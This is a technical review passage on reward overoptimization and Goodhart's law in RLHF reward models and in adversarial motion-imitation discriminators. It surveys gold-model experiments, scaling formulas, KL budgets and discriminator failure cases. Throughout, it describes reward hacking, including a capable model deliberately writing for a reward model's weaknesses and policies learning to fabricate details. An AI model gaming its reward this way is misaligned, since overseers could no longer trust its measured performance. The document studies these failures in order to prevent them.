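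The assumption of unlimited data also matters. AMP's 434 seconds of locomotion contain about 13,000 transitions at 30 per second. A simulated humanoid will almost never reproduce one exactly, so a discriminator that could represent any function would score those 13,000 transitions 1 and everything else −1, and the policy would receive no reward whatever it did. Real discriminators avoid this because neural networks tend to give similar scores to similar inputs, and because the gradient penalty keeps the score from changing abruptly around recorded motion.

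AMP thus works partly because its discriminator is not ideal. High scores have to spread from recorded motion to nearby motion, and the density-ratio theorem doesn't specify how far or in which directions they should spread. Any flaws that a policy can exploit are likely to be in how the scores spread, and only experiments can show how serious those flaws are.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimizing a proxy breaks its relationship to the goal. The table's answer-length examples come from Gao and colleagues, who had seen overlong answers in practice. The motion examples are hypothetical.

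| Kind | What goes wrong | With a reward model | With a motion discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regressional** | Choosing high scores also chooses favourable errors | The top-scoring reply out of many is partly one that the model happened to overrate | The policy settles on strides that the discriminator happens to overrate |
| **Extremal** | Optimization reaches a region where the usual relationship no longer holds | Longer answers were better in the training data, so the model rewards length past the point where it helps | Runners in the clips lean forward, so the discriminator at first scores an extreme lean highly |
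| **Causal** | The policy changes the proxy without changing what made it a good sign | Informative answers tend to be long, and the policy adds length without information | People with good balance swing their arms, and the policy adds the swing without the balance |
| **Adversarial** | An agent with other goals takes advantage of the proxy | A capable model deliberately writes for the reward model's weaknesses | A company tunes its robot to a published discriminator to win a ranking |

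The regressional kind has a simple formula. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold reward X plus an error Z, where X and Z are independent, normally distributed and average 0. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold reward at a given score is

expected X = score × Var(X) / ( Var(X) + Var(Z) )

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the gold reward and the error have equal variances, a reply that scores 4 has an expected gold reward of 2, so half of the apparent gain is real. If the error's variance is three times that of the gold reward, the expected gold reward is 1.

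Under these assumptions, a higher score always means a higher expected gold reward. This kind of noise can therefore make the expected gold reward rise less than the score, but it cannot make it fall. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall in their experiments, so there must have been another cause, which they expected to be mostly extremal Goodhart.

The assumption of normal errors matters a great deal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same sum of goal and error with other distributions. If the error has a heavier power-law tail than the goal, so that very large errors are more common than very large goal values, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores, because those scores come mostly from huge errors. In this respect AMP's bounded style reward is safer than an unbounded reward model, because it can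 be wrong by at most 1 per step. However, if a motion deserves 0 and receives 1, the policy can still learn to exploit it by repeating it at every step.

Despite the name adversarial imitation learning, AMP does not clearly involve adversarial Goodhart, because its policy has access to the discriminator only through the rewards it receives. Whether a trained policy counts as an adversarial agent depends partly on the definition. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where an incentive creates the problem, as in the story of officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. Gao and colleagues reserve the category for policies that actively manipulate the proxy. They considered their 2022 language models too weak to do so, and warned that their results might not hold for more capable ones.

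Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that periodically training a new reward model on fresh human comparisons would reduce the extremal effect but not the regressional one. Updating a discriminator should likewise correct an extreme lean once it appears among the negative examples.

### When it is safe to optimize a proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set the strictest standard for a safe proxy. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either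 always or never cleans a given room.

That proviso is essential. Suppose the robot can also clean a room on some days and not on others. Cleaning only the attic every day earns 1 a day from the two-room proxy and has a true value of 1. Cleaning the attic nine days in ten and the kitchen every day earns 0.9 from the proxy but has a true value of 1.9, so the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher.

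Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If policies can vary the probabilities of their actions freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and two such sums cannot order every pair of policies the same way unless their weights are essentially the same. The result still holds for policies that are close to the best, but with a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

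By this standard almost every learned reward is hackable, so the theorem is not much help in choosing between them. It also does not imply that training will find the bad policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which training is unlikely to find.

The theorem applies to a fixed pair of rewards in an environment with finitely many states. A humanoid's states are continuous, but the more important difference is that the style reward changes. Within one round of AMP, the discriminator is fixed while the policy updates, so the theorem's reasoning applies to that version of the reward. Over a whole run, an ideal style reward is not a weighted sum with fixed weights, because doing something more often lowers the reward for each repetition. Skalse and colleagues' proof does not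 cover such a reward, so it does not establish whether co-training is safe.

### Why more optimization can reverse the gains

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) explains how the true reward can rise and then fall even when the proxy contains no noise. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a shape with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it meets a face, then along the face, which can lower the true reward.

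In a simplified case, let x be a character's speed and y its arm swing, each between 0 and 1. Viewers value x + y, but the proxy is 2x − y because it penalizes effort. The character starts at x = 0 and y = 1, standing still and swinging its arms fully. The proxy rises fastest when the character adds two units of speed for each unit of arm swing it removes. This leads to x = 1 and y = 0.5, where the viewers' value has risen from 1 to 1.5. The character cannot go any faster, so it can only raise the proxy further by reducing its arm swing. At x = 1 and y = 0, the proxy has risen from 1.5 to 2 and the viewers' value has fallen back to 1.

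Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such reversals are in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems. They drew true rewards at random and made proxies at varying distances from them. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Reversals are therefore common but not inevitable, though this rate is not an estimate for discriminators or reward models, whose errors are not random in this way. Karwowski and colleagues also derived an early-stopping rule that provably prevents a reversal, but using it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average.

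With a co-trained discriminator, the direction of the reward changes as the policy changes. If the recordings contain plenty of arm swing and the policy begins to drop it, the ideal style reward for arm swing increases, which counteracts the loss of arm swing in the example. This is a good reason to expect fewer reversals of this kind in AMP. But the stopping rule's guarantee does not apply here, because it assumes a fixed proxy.

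### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A less demanding standard is that optimizing the proxy should not lower the true reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require only that the proxy and the true reward correlate over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. They call the proxy hackable if the best policy for it has a lower true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulator example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys under normal human driving, but a policy trained on it blocks the on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway can go faster.

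Their main theorem limits how badly things can go. Measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between the rewards. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) )

where χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It is the average, over what the new policy does, of how many times more often it does it than the base policy, minus 1.

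For example, the correlation might be 0.8 and the proxy gain 1. If the new policy keeps only half of the base policy's behaviour and does that half twice as often, χ² is 1 and the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. If it keeps only a fifth and does that fifth five times as often, for the same proxy gain, χ² is 4 and the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, for preference comparisons, the amount of data can also limit the gain.

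The theorem measures distance by the states a policy reaches as well as the actions it chooses. Including states makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but it matters for a policy that acts over many steps, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of insulin treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalizing changes in action alone did not improve on the base policy, which scored about −73,000 on the true reward. Penalizing changes in both states and actions raised the score to about −48,000, while using no penalty lowered it to −599,000. A KL penalty on actions alone would probably also be a poor safeguard for a walking body, where a slightly different push at each step can end in a fall.

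Laidlaw and colleagues estimate this distance by training a discriminator alongside the policy, an approach they take partly from Ho and Ermon. But they use the discriminator to restrain the optimization of a separate reward. When AMP includes a task reward, its discriminator similarly keeps the policy near the recordings while the task reward pulls it away. A motion discriminator therefore corresponds to RLHF's KL penalty at least as much as to its reward model.

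AMP's style reward restrains the policy less than either divergence does. Suppose a behaviour is a thousand times as common in the policy as in the reference. Its term in the KL divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9, and its term in χ² is 999. An ideal AMP discriminator lowers the reward by 0.75 compared with a perfect match, which is the most it can ever subtract. The theorem also requires the new policy to avoid anything the base policy never does, whereas AMP permits such behaviour for a fixed penalty. The recordings are not a base policy in the theorem's sense, because the simulated body may be unable to reproduce them and they contain no commands on which to measure success.

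A reward that changes during training can still have a guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for its updated reward does at least as well on the true reward as the reference policy. Its updates use feedback to repair the reward, but AMP's updates have no comparable source of information about whether the true reward is rising or falling.

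## Language-model experiments that measure overoptimization against a known true reward

To find out whether the true reward is rising or falling, researchers have to measure it at many points in many training runs. Human judgments are noisy and policies often differ only slightly, so each measurement would need many human comparisons. Most experiments on overoptimization therefore use a gold reward that a computer can calculate.

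### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues set the pattern in 2022. Their gold reward was a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which Ouyang and colleagues had fitted to human comparisons. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of replies to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both replies, and the higher-scoring one counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers kept 10% for testing.
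3. Smaller reward models, the proxies, trained on these comparisons. They had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. The researchers optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold model's.

The gold score did not influence the policy in the last step. All scores are relative to the initial policy's average, and Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

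They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n replies and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n needs no further training, and its KL divergence from the initial policy follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 5.9 for the best of 1,000 replies and 10.0 for the best of 60,000.

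One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 replies by proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored 0.90 and −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.95 and 0.55. The gold score varies erratically like this on a single question, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many questions.

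### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the initial policy as d = √KL. On average, the gold reward R followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly they turn into losses, though the values differ between the two methods. The researchers found the formulas by trial rather than deriving them from a theory. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

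The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where its slope, α − β − β log d, is zero. This is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β × d. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, which are illustrative values and not fitted ones, the peak is at d = 10.3, or a KL divergence of about 106, and the gold reward there is 3.1. By d = 20 the gold reward has fallen to 2.0, and at d = 28 the policy is no better than when it started. The proxy score rises throughout, roughly in proportion to d.

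KL divergences from best-of-n and reinforcement learning are not comparable. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, so its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the changes made by earlier steps, and the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A KL divergence of 10 is therefore extreme for best-of-n but modest for reinforcement learning. Plotting gold reward against proxy score instead makes the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

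### What moves the peak

In the reinforcement-learning fits, α hardly depends on the proxy's size, while β shrinks smoothly as the proxy grows. This helps because even a modest drop in β allows much more optimization before the true reward peaks. In the illustration, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 10.3 to d = 20.1 and raises it from 3.1 to 5.0.

More comparisons also help, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Adding new comparisons reduced the loss more than repeating the same ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655.

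Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that size had little effect on overoptimization. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but both policies' gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more.

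The KL penalty acted like early stopping. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold reward. The penalty affected gold reward only by limiting how far the policy diverged from the initial policy. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

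A newer experiment in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) fits that account. The researchers trained small Qwen and Llama models against small proxies with a KL penalty of 0.005, and used the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold reward. The gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. In one run it peaked at step 370 and stayed flat until training ended at step 600, while the proxy score kept rising. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold reward. When the researchers lowered the penalty to 0.001, the gold reward fell slightly, by 0.067 standard deviations, after its peak.

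Behaviour can change greatly while the average stays flat. Wang and colleagues compared two proxies, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, which both predicted 79.8% of held-out preferences correctly. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, compared with 83% to 95% before training. Policies trained against the Llama proxy mostly stopped doing this, but they also left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up. Neither proxy could check facts, and their accuracy did not indicate which bad habit each would encourage.

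### Training a new reward model partway through

Instead of freezing one proxy for the whole run, researchers can periodically train a new one on comparisons of the policy's latest replies. Gao and colleagues did not try this, but they worked out what their formula implies. Suppose the policy travels a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each. One round covers a distance of d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The k rounds together give

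R = d (α − β log d + β log k)

This is β d log k more than a single proxy would give. With α = 1 and β = 0.3 as before, the formula gives these gold rewards:

| Distance d | One proxy | Four rounds, each with a new proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| 10.3 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 10.3 |
| 28 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| 41.2 | −4.8 | 12.4 |

At d = 10.3, four rounds add about 4.3. The peak is four times as far out and four times as high as with one round, because each round can continue to its own peak.

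The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. It must eventually fail, because it predicts that gains grow without limit as k increases. AMP updates its discriminator in each of tens of thousands of rounds, but that number is not a suitable value for k. Each round covers far too short a distance for the fit to be reliable, and the formula assumes new labels from the gold source, which AMP does not have.

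The four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues comes close to a test. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against proxies of 70 or 160 million parameters, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to compare replies to 1,000 instructions in each round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar divergences, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed but not closed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. A log k term would produce roughly this pattern, since log k rises by 0.69 from round one to round two but only by 0.29 from round three to round four.

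The formula's assumptions held up less well. The most successful version trained each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far, so the proxies improved and β presumably fell. It also reset the policy to its original state at the start of every round, so the distances did not accumulate. The formula instead describes a policy that continues from where the last round left it. A policy trained that way overoptimized in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A policy that used the same method of combining data but restarted each time improved in every round, so new labels can correct the reward model without undoing what the policy has already learned.

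Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining the reward model can even reinforce its errors. Standard methods update the policy to raise its current score and ignore that its replies will become the reward model's next training data. In a ten-dimensional artificial problem with a known true reward, standard iterated training approached the best solution, then drifted away. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward.

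Gauthier and colleagues also tested a correction for this effect on a 1-billion-parameter language model. Excluding ties, a judge model preferred the corrected version to standard iterated training in 63% of comparisons when the correction used the simulated preferences directly, and in 55% when it did not. This suggests that standard iteration can be improved, but it does not show that retraining was worse than freezing, because the experiment compared the two forms of iteration only with each other.

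Training can also use the true reward without a new reward model. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy's score with the gold score on a random sample of replies, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy's score was too far above the gold score. With checks on 20% of replies and mild penalties, judge models preferred the trained policy to the starting model 71% of the time. With checks on 2% and penalties ten times as large, the figure was 67%, the same as with no checks. They attribute part of the difference to rare, very large penalties making training noisy.

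It may take some time to see whether a change to the reward model has worked. In a follow-up paper, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a reward model partway through training, for example by making it score headings or lists higher. They forecast how a feature of the replies, such as length, would change by looking at how it varied with the change in score. If the replies whose scores rose most were also the longest, replies should grow longer. All 20 of their consistent forecasts got the direction right. The same method ranked the edits well by how much they would change the gap between proxy and gold reward over the first 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but by step 200 the order had reversed. Three real upgrades to the reward model, unlike the artificial edits, kept their order.

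Some newer methods update the reward model almost continuously, which brings them closer to AMP. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes lightweight updates that use the policy's internal activity as an extra input. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model uses its own scores to divide the policy's latest replies into good and bad examples, then trains on them. This kind of update adds no human judgment and lacks the fixed recordings that AMP's discriminator trains on in every round. A bad reply with a mistakenly high score could therefore be used as a good example.

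### How much optimization a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no tidy formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model. Imagine a large pool of possible replies whose gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each reply suits a given prompt with probability p. A policy can learn from M comparisons and can move a KL divergence of at most K from a base policy that has no information about the rewards. Its average gain in gold reward then satisfies

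gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, and the proof derives a separate ceiling from each.

The first ceiling comes from the distance. A policy with a distance budget of K can do roughly no better than choosing the best of e^K random replies. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is about σ √(2 log N) above the average, or σ √(2K) when N = e^K.

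The second limit comes from the comparison data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about other replies, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the top reply out of about 2pM, for a gain of about σ √(2 log(2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to these upper limits. One way is to take about √(2M) replies and rank them completely by comparing every pair. Using √M replies instead of M halves the logarithm of the number of replies, so for large budgets the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. The same scaling holds when the comparisons are noisy.

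If p is 1% and there are 300,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.7σ. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Ten times as much data justifies raising the budget by log 10, or 2.3.

This rule is hard to apply directly to reinforcement learning, where much of the KL divergence comes from changes that do not affect the reward. In the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the rule would give a KL budget below 7, yet the gold reward did not collapse until the divergence was near 200. The rule is probably more useful for deciding how a budget should grow with the data than for setting its initial size. The theorem also gives a ceiling that levels off, which explains why further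 optimization stops helping but does not predict how far the gold reward will fall if it continues.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached when choosing from up to 8,192 replies per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

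The evidence for the exact form is weaker, because log M without the square root explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, log M did slightly better for this proxy. The square root had a clearer advantage with the two larger proxies and noiseless labels. The researchers increased M by adding new prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the curves reflect a wider range of prompts as well as more comparisons. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled replies that approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, rather than training a policy with reinforcement learning.

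### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some methods train the language model directly on preference comparisons, so there is no separate network whose score the policy could exploit. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) still found the same rise and fall with DPO and two related methods.

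Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With loose limits on the KL divergence, the largest models often did best after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, although a quadratic in d did about as well. The smallest model overoptimized soonest, whereas Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference. But in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy is in effect a smaller reward model.

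Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to replies that the comparisons leave out. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, and the reference model gives A and B the same probability. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody rates C. The training loss is lowest whenever the policy makes A and B equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does one that almost always gives C and splits the remainder evenly between A and B. The same comparisons would also leave a reward model's score for C undetermined. Overoptimization can therefore result from having too few comparisons for the number of possible replies, even if the policy never searches for weaknesses in a separate network.

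### The limits of a gold model, and the missing curve for motion

Experiments with a gold model can measure overoptimization because they leave out one source of it, which is any difference between the gold model's scores and what people actually want. They measure only how far a proxy's score departs from the gold model's. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. If a gold model had learned the same mistake from its labels, the gold reward would have risen even though the hand held nothing.

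Gold and proxy models may also share errors. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 models and noted that correlation between reward models could keep their results from applying to people. A policy that exploited a shared error would raise both scores, so the measured gap would be too small. Later studies reduce this risk by using gold models or judges from other model families. Wang, Du and colleagues, for example, found that judges from an unrelated family, though still language models, agreed with their gold reward on about 86% of pairs.

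No one appears to have published an equivalent of Gao and colleagues' curve for motion discriminators, plotting the discriminator's score and an independent gold reward against the amount of optimization. The closest results come from related problems. *Exploring Text-to-Motion Generation with Human Preference* (2024) describes a reward model fitted to preferences between generated motions. The model overfitted the small dataset, so its training loss fell to 0 while its loss on other data rose. The policy then chose outputs that were very improbable under the reference model, and both the reward and the KL divergence exploded. This is a clear case of exploitation on motion data, but the reward came from preferences, not a discriminator.

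*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) used a discriminator to restrain the policy. The researchers trained the discriminator in advance to estimate how far the policy had moved from the reward model's training data, then froze it and subtracted a penalty based on its estimate from the reward. None of the four penalty strengths helped. The policy seems to have exploited the discriminator as well, and it performed even worse than without the penalty.

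*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) reports a third case, in videos rather than simulated bodies. Fine-tuning a video-editing model on a learned reward removed 61% of the motion from a set of moving clips. A measure of how well the video matched its text improved at the same time, so a single quality score would not have shown the loss.

Researchers could measure the missing curve with existing methods. They could fit a large model to viewers' comparisons of movements and use it as the gold reward, then train policies against small discriminators and record both scores. To keep the discriminator's score on a fixed scale, they could freeze copies of it at several stages. They would also need a distance measure other than KL divergence from the untrained policy. It would be easier to replace the recordings with the behaviour of a trained expert whose true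 reward is known, as Ho and Ermon did. Imitation-learning researchers have used such experts for years, mostly to see how well a policy copies them, and some of their experiments also show what a discriminator rewards by mistake.

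## Imitation-learning experiments that show what discriminators reward by mistake

In the simplest of these experiments, Peng and colleagues trained each AMP policy to imitate a single recorded clip with no task reward, so the policy could earn only the style reward. They then measured how closely each policy reproduced its clip, using a formula that was not used in training.

The pose error is the average distance between the simulated character's joints and the recorded actor's, with both pelvises placed at the same point. AMP does not keep a policy in time with the clip, so a good copy that runs slightly late would seem to have a large error. Peng and colleagues therefore aligned the two motions before computing the error, using dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses one sequence until it best fits the other. The resulting error does not measure tempo or the path of the pelvis,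 so it would not reveal a walk at the wrong speed or a jump that is too low.

They compared AMP with motion tracking, an older method whose hand-written reward scores how well the character matches the clip's pose at each moment. The table gives the humanoid's average pose errors in centimetres.

| Skill | Motion tracking | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Front-flip | 27.8 | 42.5 |
| Back-flip | 7.6 | 15.0 |
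| Side-flip | 19.1 | 12.4 |
| Roll | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| Jump | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Run | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Cartwheel | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Spin-kick | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Zombie walk | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Jog | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| Dance | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Crawl | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Spin | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Walk | 1.8 | 3.0 |

AMP did better on the side-flip and the spin, although the spin's difference is smaller than the variation between tracking runs. It did worse on the other 12 skills and on all six motions of a simulated dog and a T-Rex. This is unsurprising because the tracking reward penalizes pose differences directly. For the humanoid, AMP's errors were below 9 centimetres on every skill except the flips, so optimizing the discriminator's score usually produced the recorded motion.

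### Removing velocities or the gradient penalty

Peng and colleagues also trained policies with parts of AMP switched off. When the discriminator received poses but no velocities, the character often failed to learn the roll and held a fixed pose on the ground.

In principle, two successive poses are enough to calculate velocity. But a joint that turns at 180 degrees per second moves only 6 degrees in a thirtieth of a second, so a frame from the middle of a roll looks almost the same as one of a character lying still. The gradient penalty probably makes this worse, because it discourages sharp changes in the score in response to small differences. An explicit velocity feature makes the difference large.

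Of the AMP failures, this one looks most like exploitation. The reward was meant to exclude lying still, and the missing feature made stillness hard to distinguish from rolling. The evidence is incomplete because the reported results are pose errors and videos, not the style reward for the held pose. An ideal discriminator would have given that pose almost no reward, since the policy produced it constantly and the clip contained it for an instant at most.

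Lee and colleagues point out that AMP's features include velocities but omit momentum and contact forces, which a robot must control to recover from a shove. They train their discriminator on those quantities instead.

Without the gradient penalty, performance fluctuated widely during training and the final policies had visible artifacts. This probably happened because the error in the learned reward kept shifting, which leads to the overshooting described earlier. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025), a paper on an alternative to AMP, offers some support. It describes a test that paused the policy while continuing to train an AMP discriminator. The rewards varied a great deal although the policy's behaviour had not changed.

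### When the reward favours staying upright

The front flip failed for a different reason. Training settled on the forward shuffle, which Peng and colleagues called a local optimum. Motion tracking can prevent this by ending an attempt when the pose strays too far from the clip. AMP does not match each moment of an attempt to a moment in the clip, so it cannot use the same rule.

The sign of the reward probably made the shuffle harder to unlearn. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines learned rewards that are never negative in tasks where an attempt can end early. Every extra step then adds to the total, so the policy gains by prolonging the attempt, whatever the discriminator has learned.

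In one experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose attempts end when it falls, researchers replaced the trained discriminator with an untrained one that gave every action a probability of 0.5. With the common reward −log(1 − D), the policy received 0.69 for each step it survived. Without using the demonstrations, it reached about a third of the expert's true reward and did better than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

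The same reward can also favour looping. In one of Kostrikov and colleagues' examples, the expert moves from position 1 to position 2 and then to a goal, where the attempt ends. A policy could instead go back from 2 to 1 once before finishing. The step back never appears in the demonstrations, so a perfectly trained discriminator gives it 0. For this looping policy, the step from 1 to 2 earns log 2, or 0.69, and the step to the goal earns log 3, or 1.10. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the loop earns 2.44 and the expert's route earns 1.78, so the policy gains by taking longer even though the discriminator is right about every step.

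The problem also occurred in practice. A simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible failed completely with this reward, even with 600 human demonstrations.

Changing the sign creates the opposite problem. The reward log D is never positive, so a policy can do best by ending the attempt quickly, even by failing. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara tested this in small grid worlds in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020). In one, opening any of four doors ended the attempt, but only the red door counted as success. Policies trained with the negative reward settled on poor solutions in worlds like this, where failure can also end an attempt.

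| Reward | Possible values | What it favours, apart from imitation |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0 or more | Making the attempt last |
| log D | 0 or less | Ending the attempt quickly |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Positive or negative | Ending quickly at first, while the policy is easy to identify |
| AMP's least-squares reward | 0 to 1 | Making the attempt last |

Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by adding an "attempt over" state to the expert's and the policy's data, so the discriminator also learns a reward for having finished. Jena and colleagues found that this worked less well when attempts could end in several ways, because the added state does not distinguish success from failure. They preferred the third reward in the table, which can be positive or negative. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for better ways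 to turn a discriminator's output into a reward.

AMP's reward is never negative, and in most tasks an attempt ends after a fall. Suppose again that each step counts 1% less than the one before. A character that tries the flip, earns 0.75 per step and falls after one second collects about 19.5 in total. Shuffling for the full 20 seconds collects about as much if it earns only 0.2 per step. A completed flip would earn more than either, so the shuffle is only a local optimum. But a character would have to learn the flip through failed attempts, which the reward discourages.

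This bias does not explain why the character lay still instead of rolling. Peng and colleagues turned off early termination for rolling, so lying still did not make the attempt last longer. The bias is useful for ordinary walking, which requires the character to stay upright. But it also means that a policy's good balance is weak evidence that its discriminator has learned anything about balance.

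### Missing clips and mode collapse

Some failures come from the recordings rather than the discriminator. In the speed-matching task, AMP policies trained on the full set of locomotion clips had a task return of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1. With only running clips the return was 0.63, and with only walking clips it was 0.46.

The walking clips contained no suitable motion for the faster commands, even though they lasted 230 seconds. The zombie dataset lasted only 18 seconds and led to a return of 0.94, but Peng and colleagues fixed the zombie's target speed at 1 metre per second, which a zombie gait can reach. The discriminator correctly classified running as unlike the walking recordings, so the limit was in the data. Adding running clips helped, whereas training the same discriminator for longer would not.

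Mode collapse can occur even when the dataset contains the right clips. Peng and colleagues report that an AMP policy trained on a large and varied dataset tends to imitate a small subset of the behaviours and may ignore others that would suit the task better. The policy may have reached a local optimum, or the task reward may favour one gait strongly enough to eliminate another, as in the earlier calculation with two gaits. This is usually not exploitation, because the behaviours the policy keeps can look natural.

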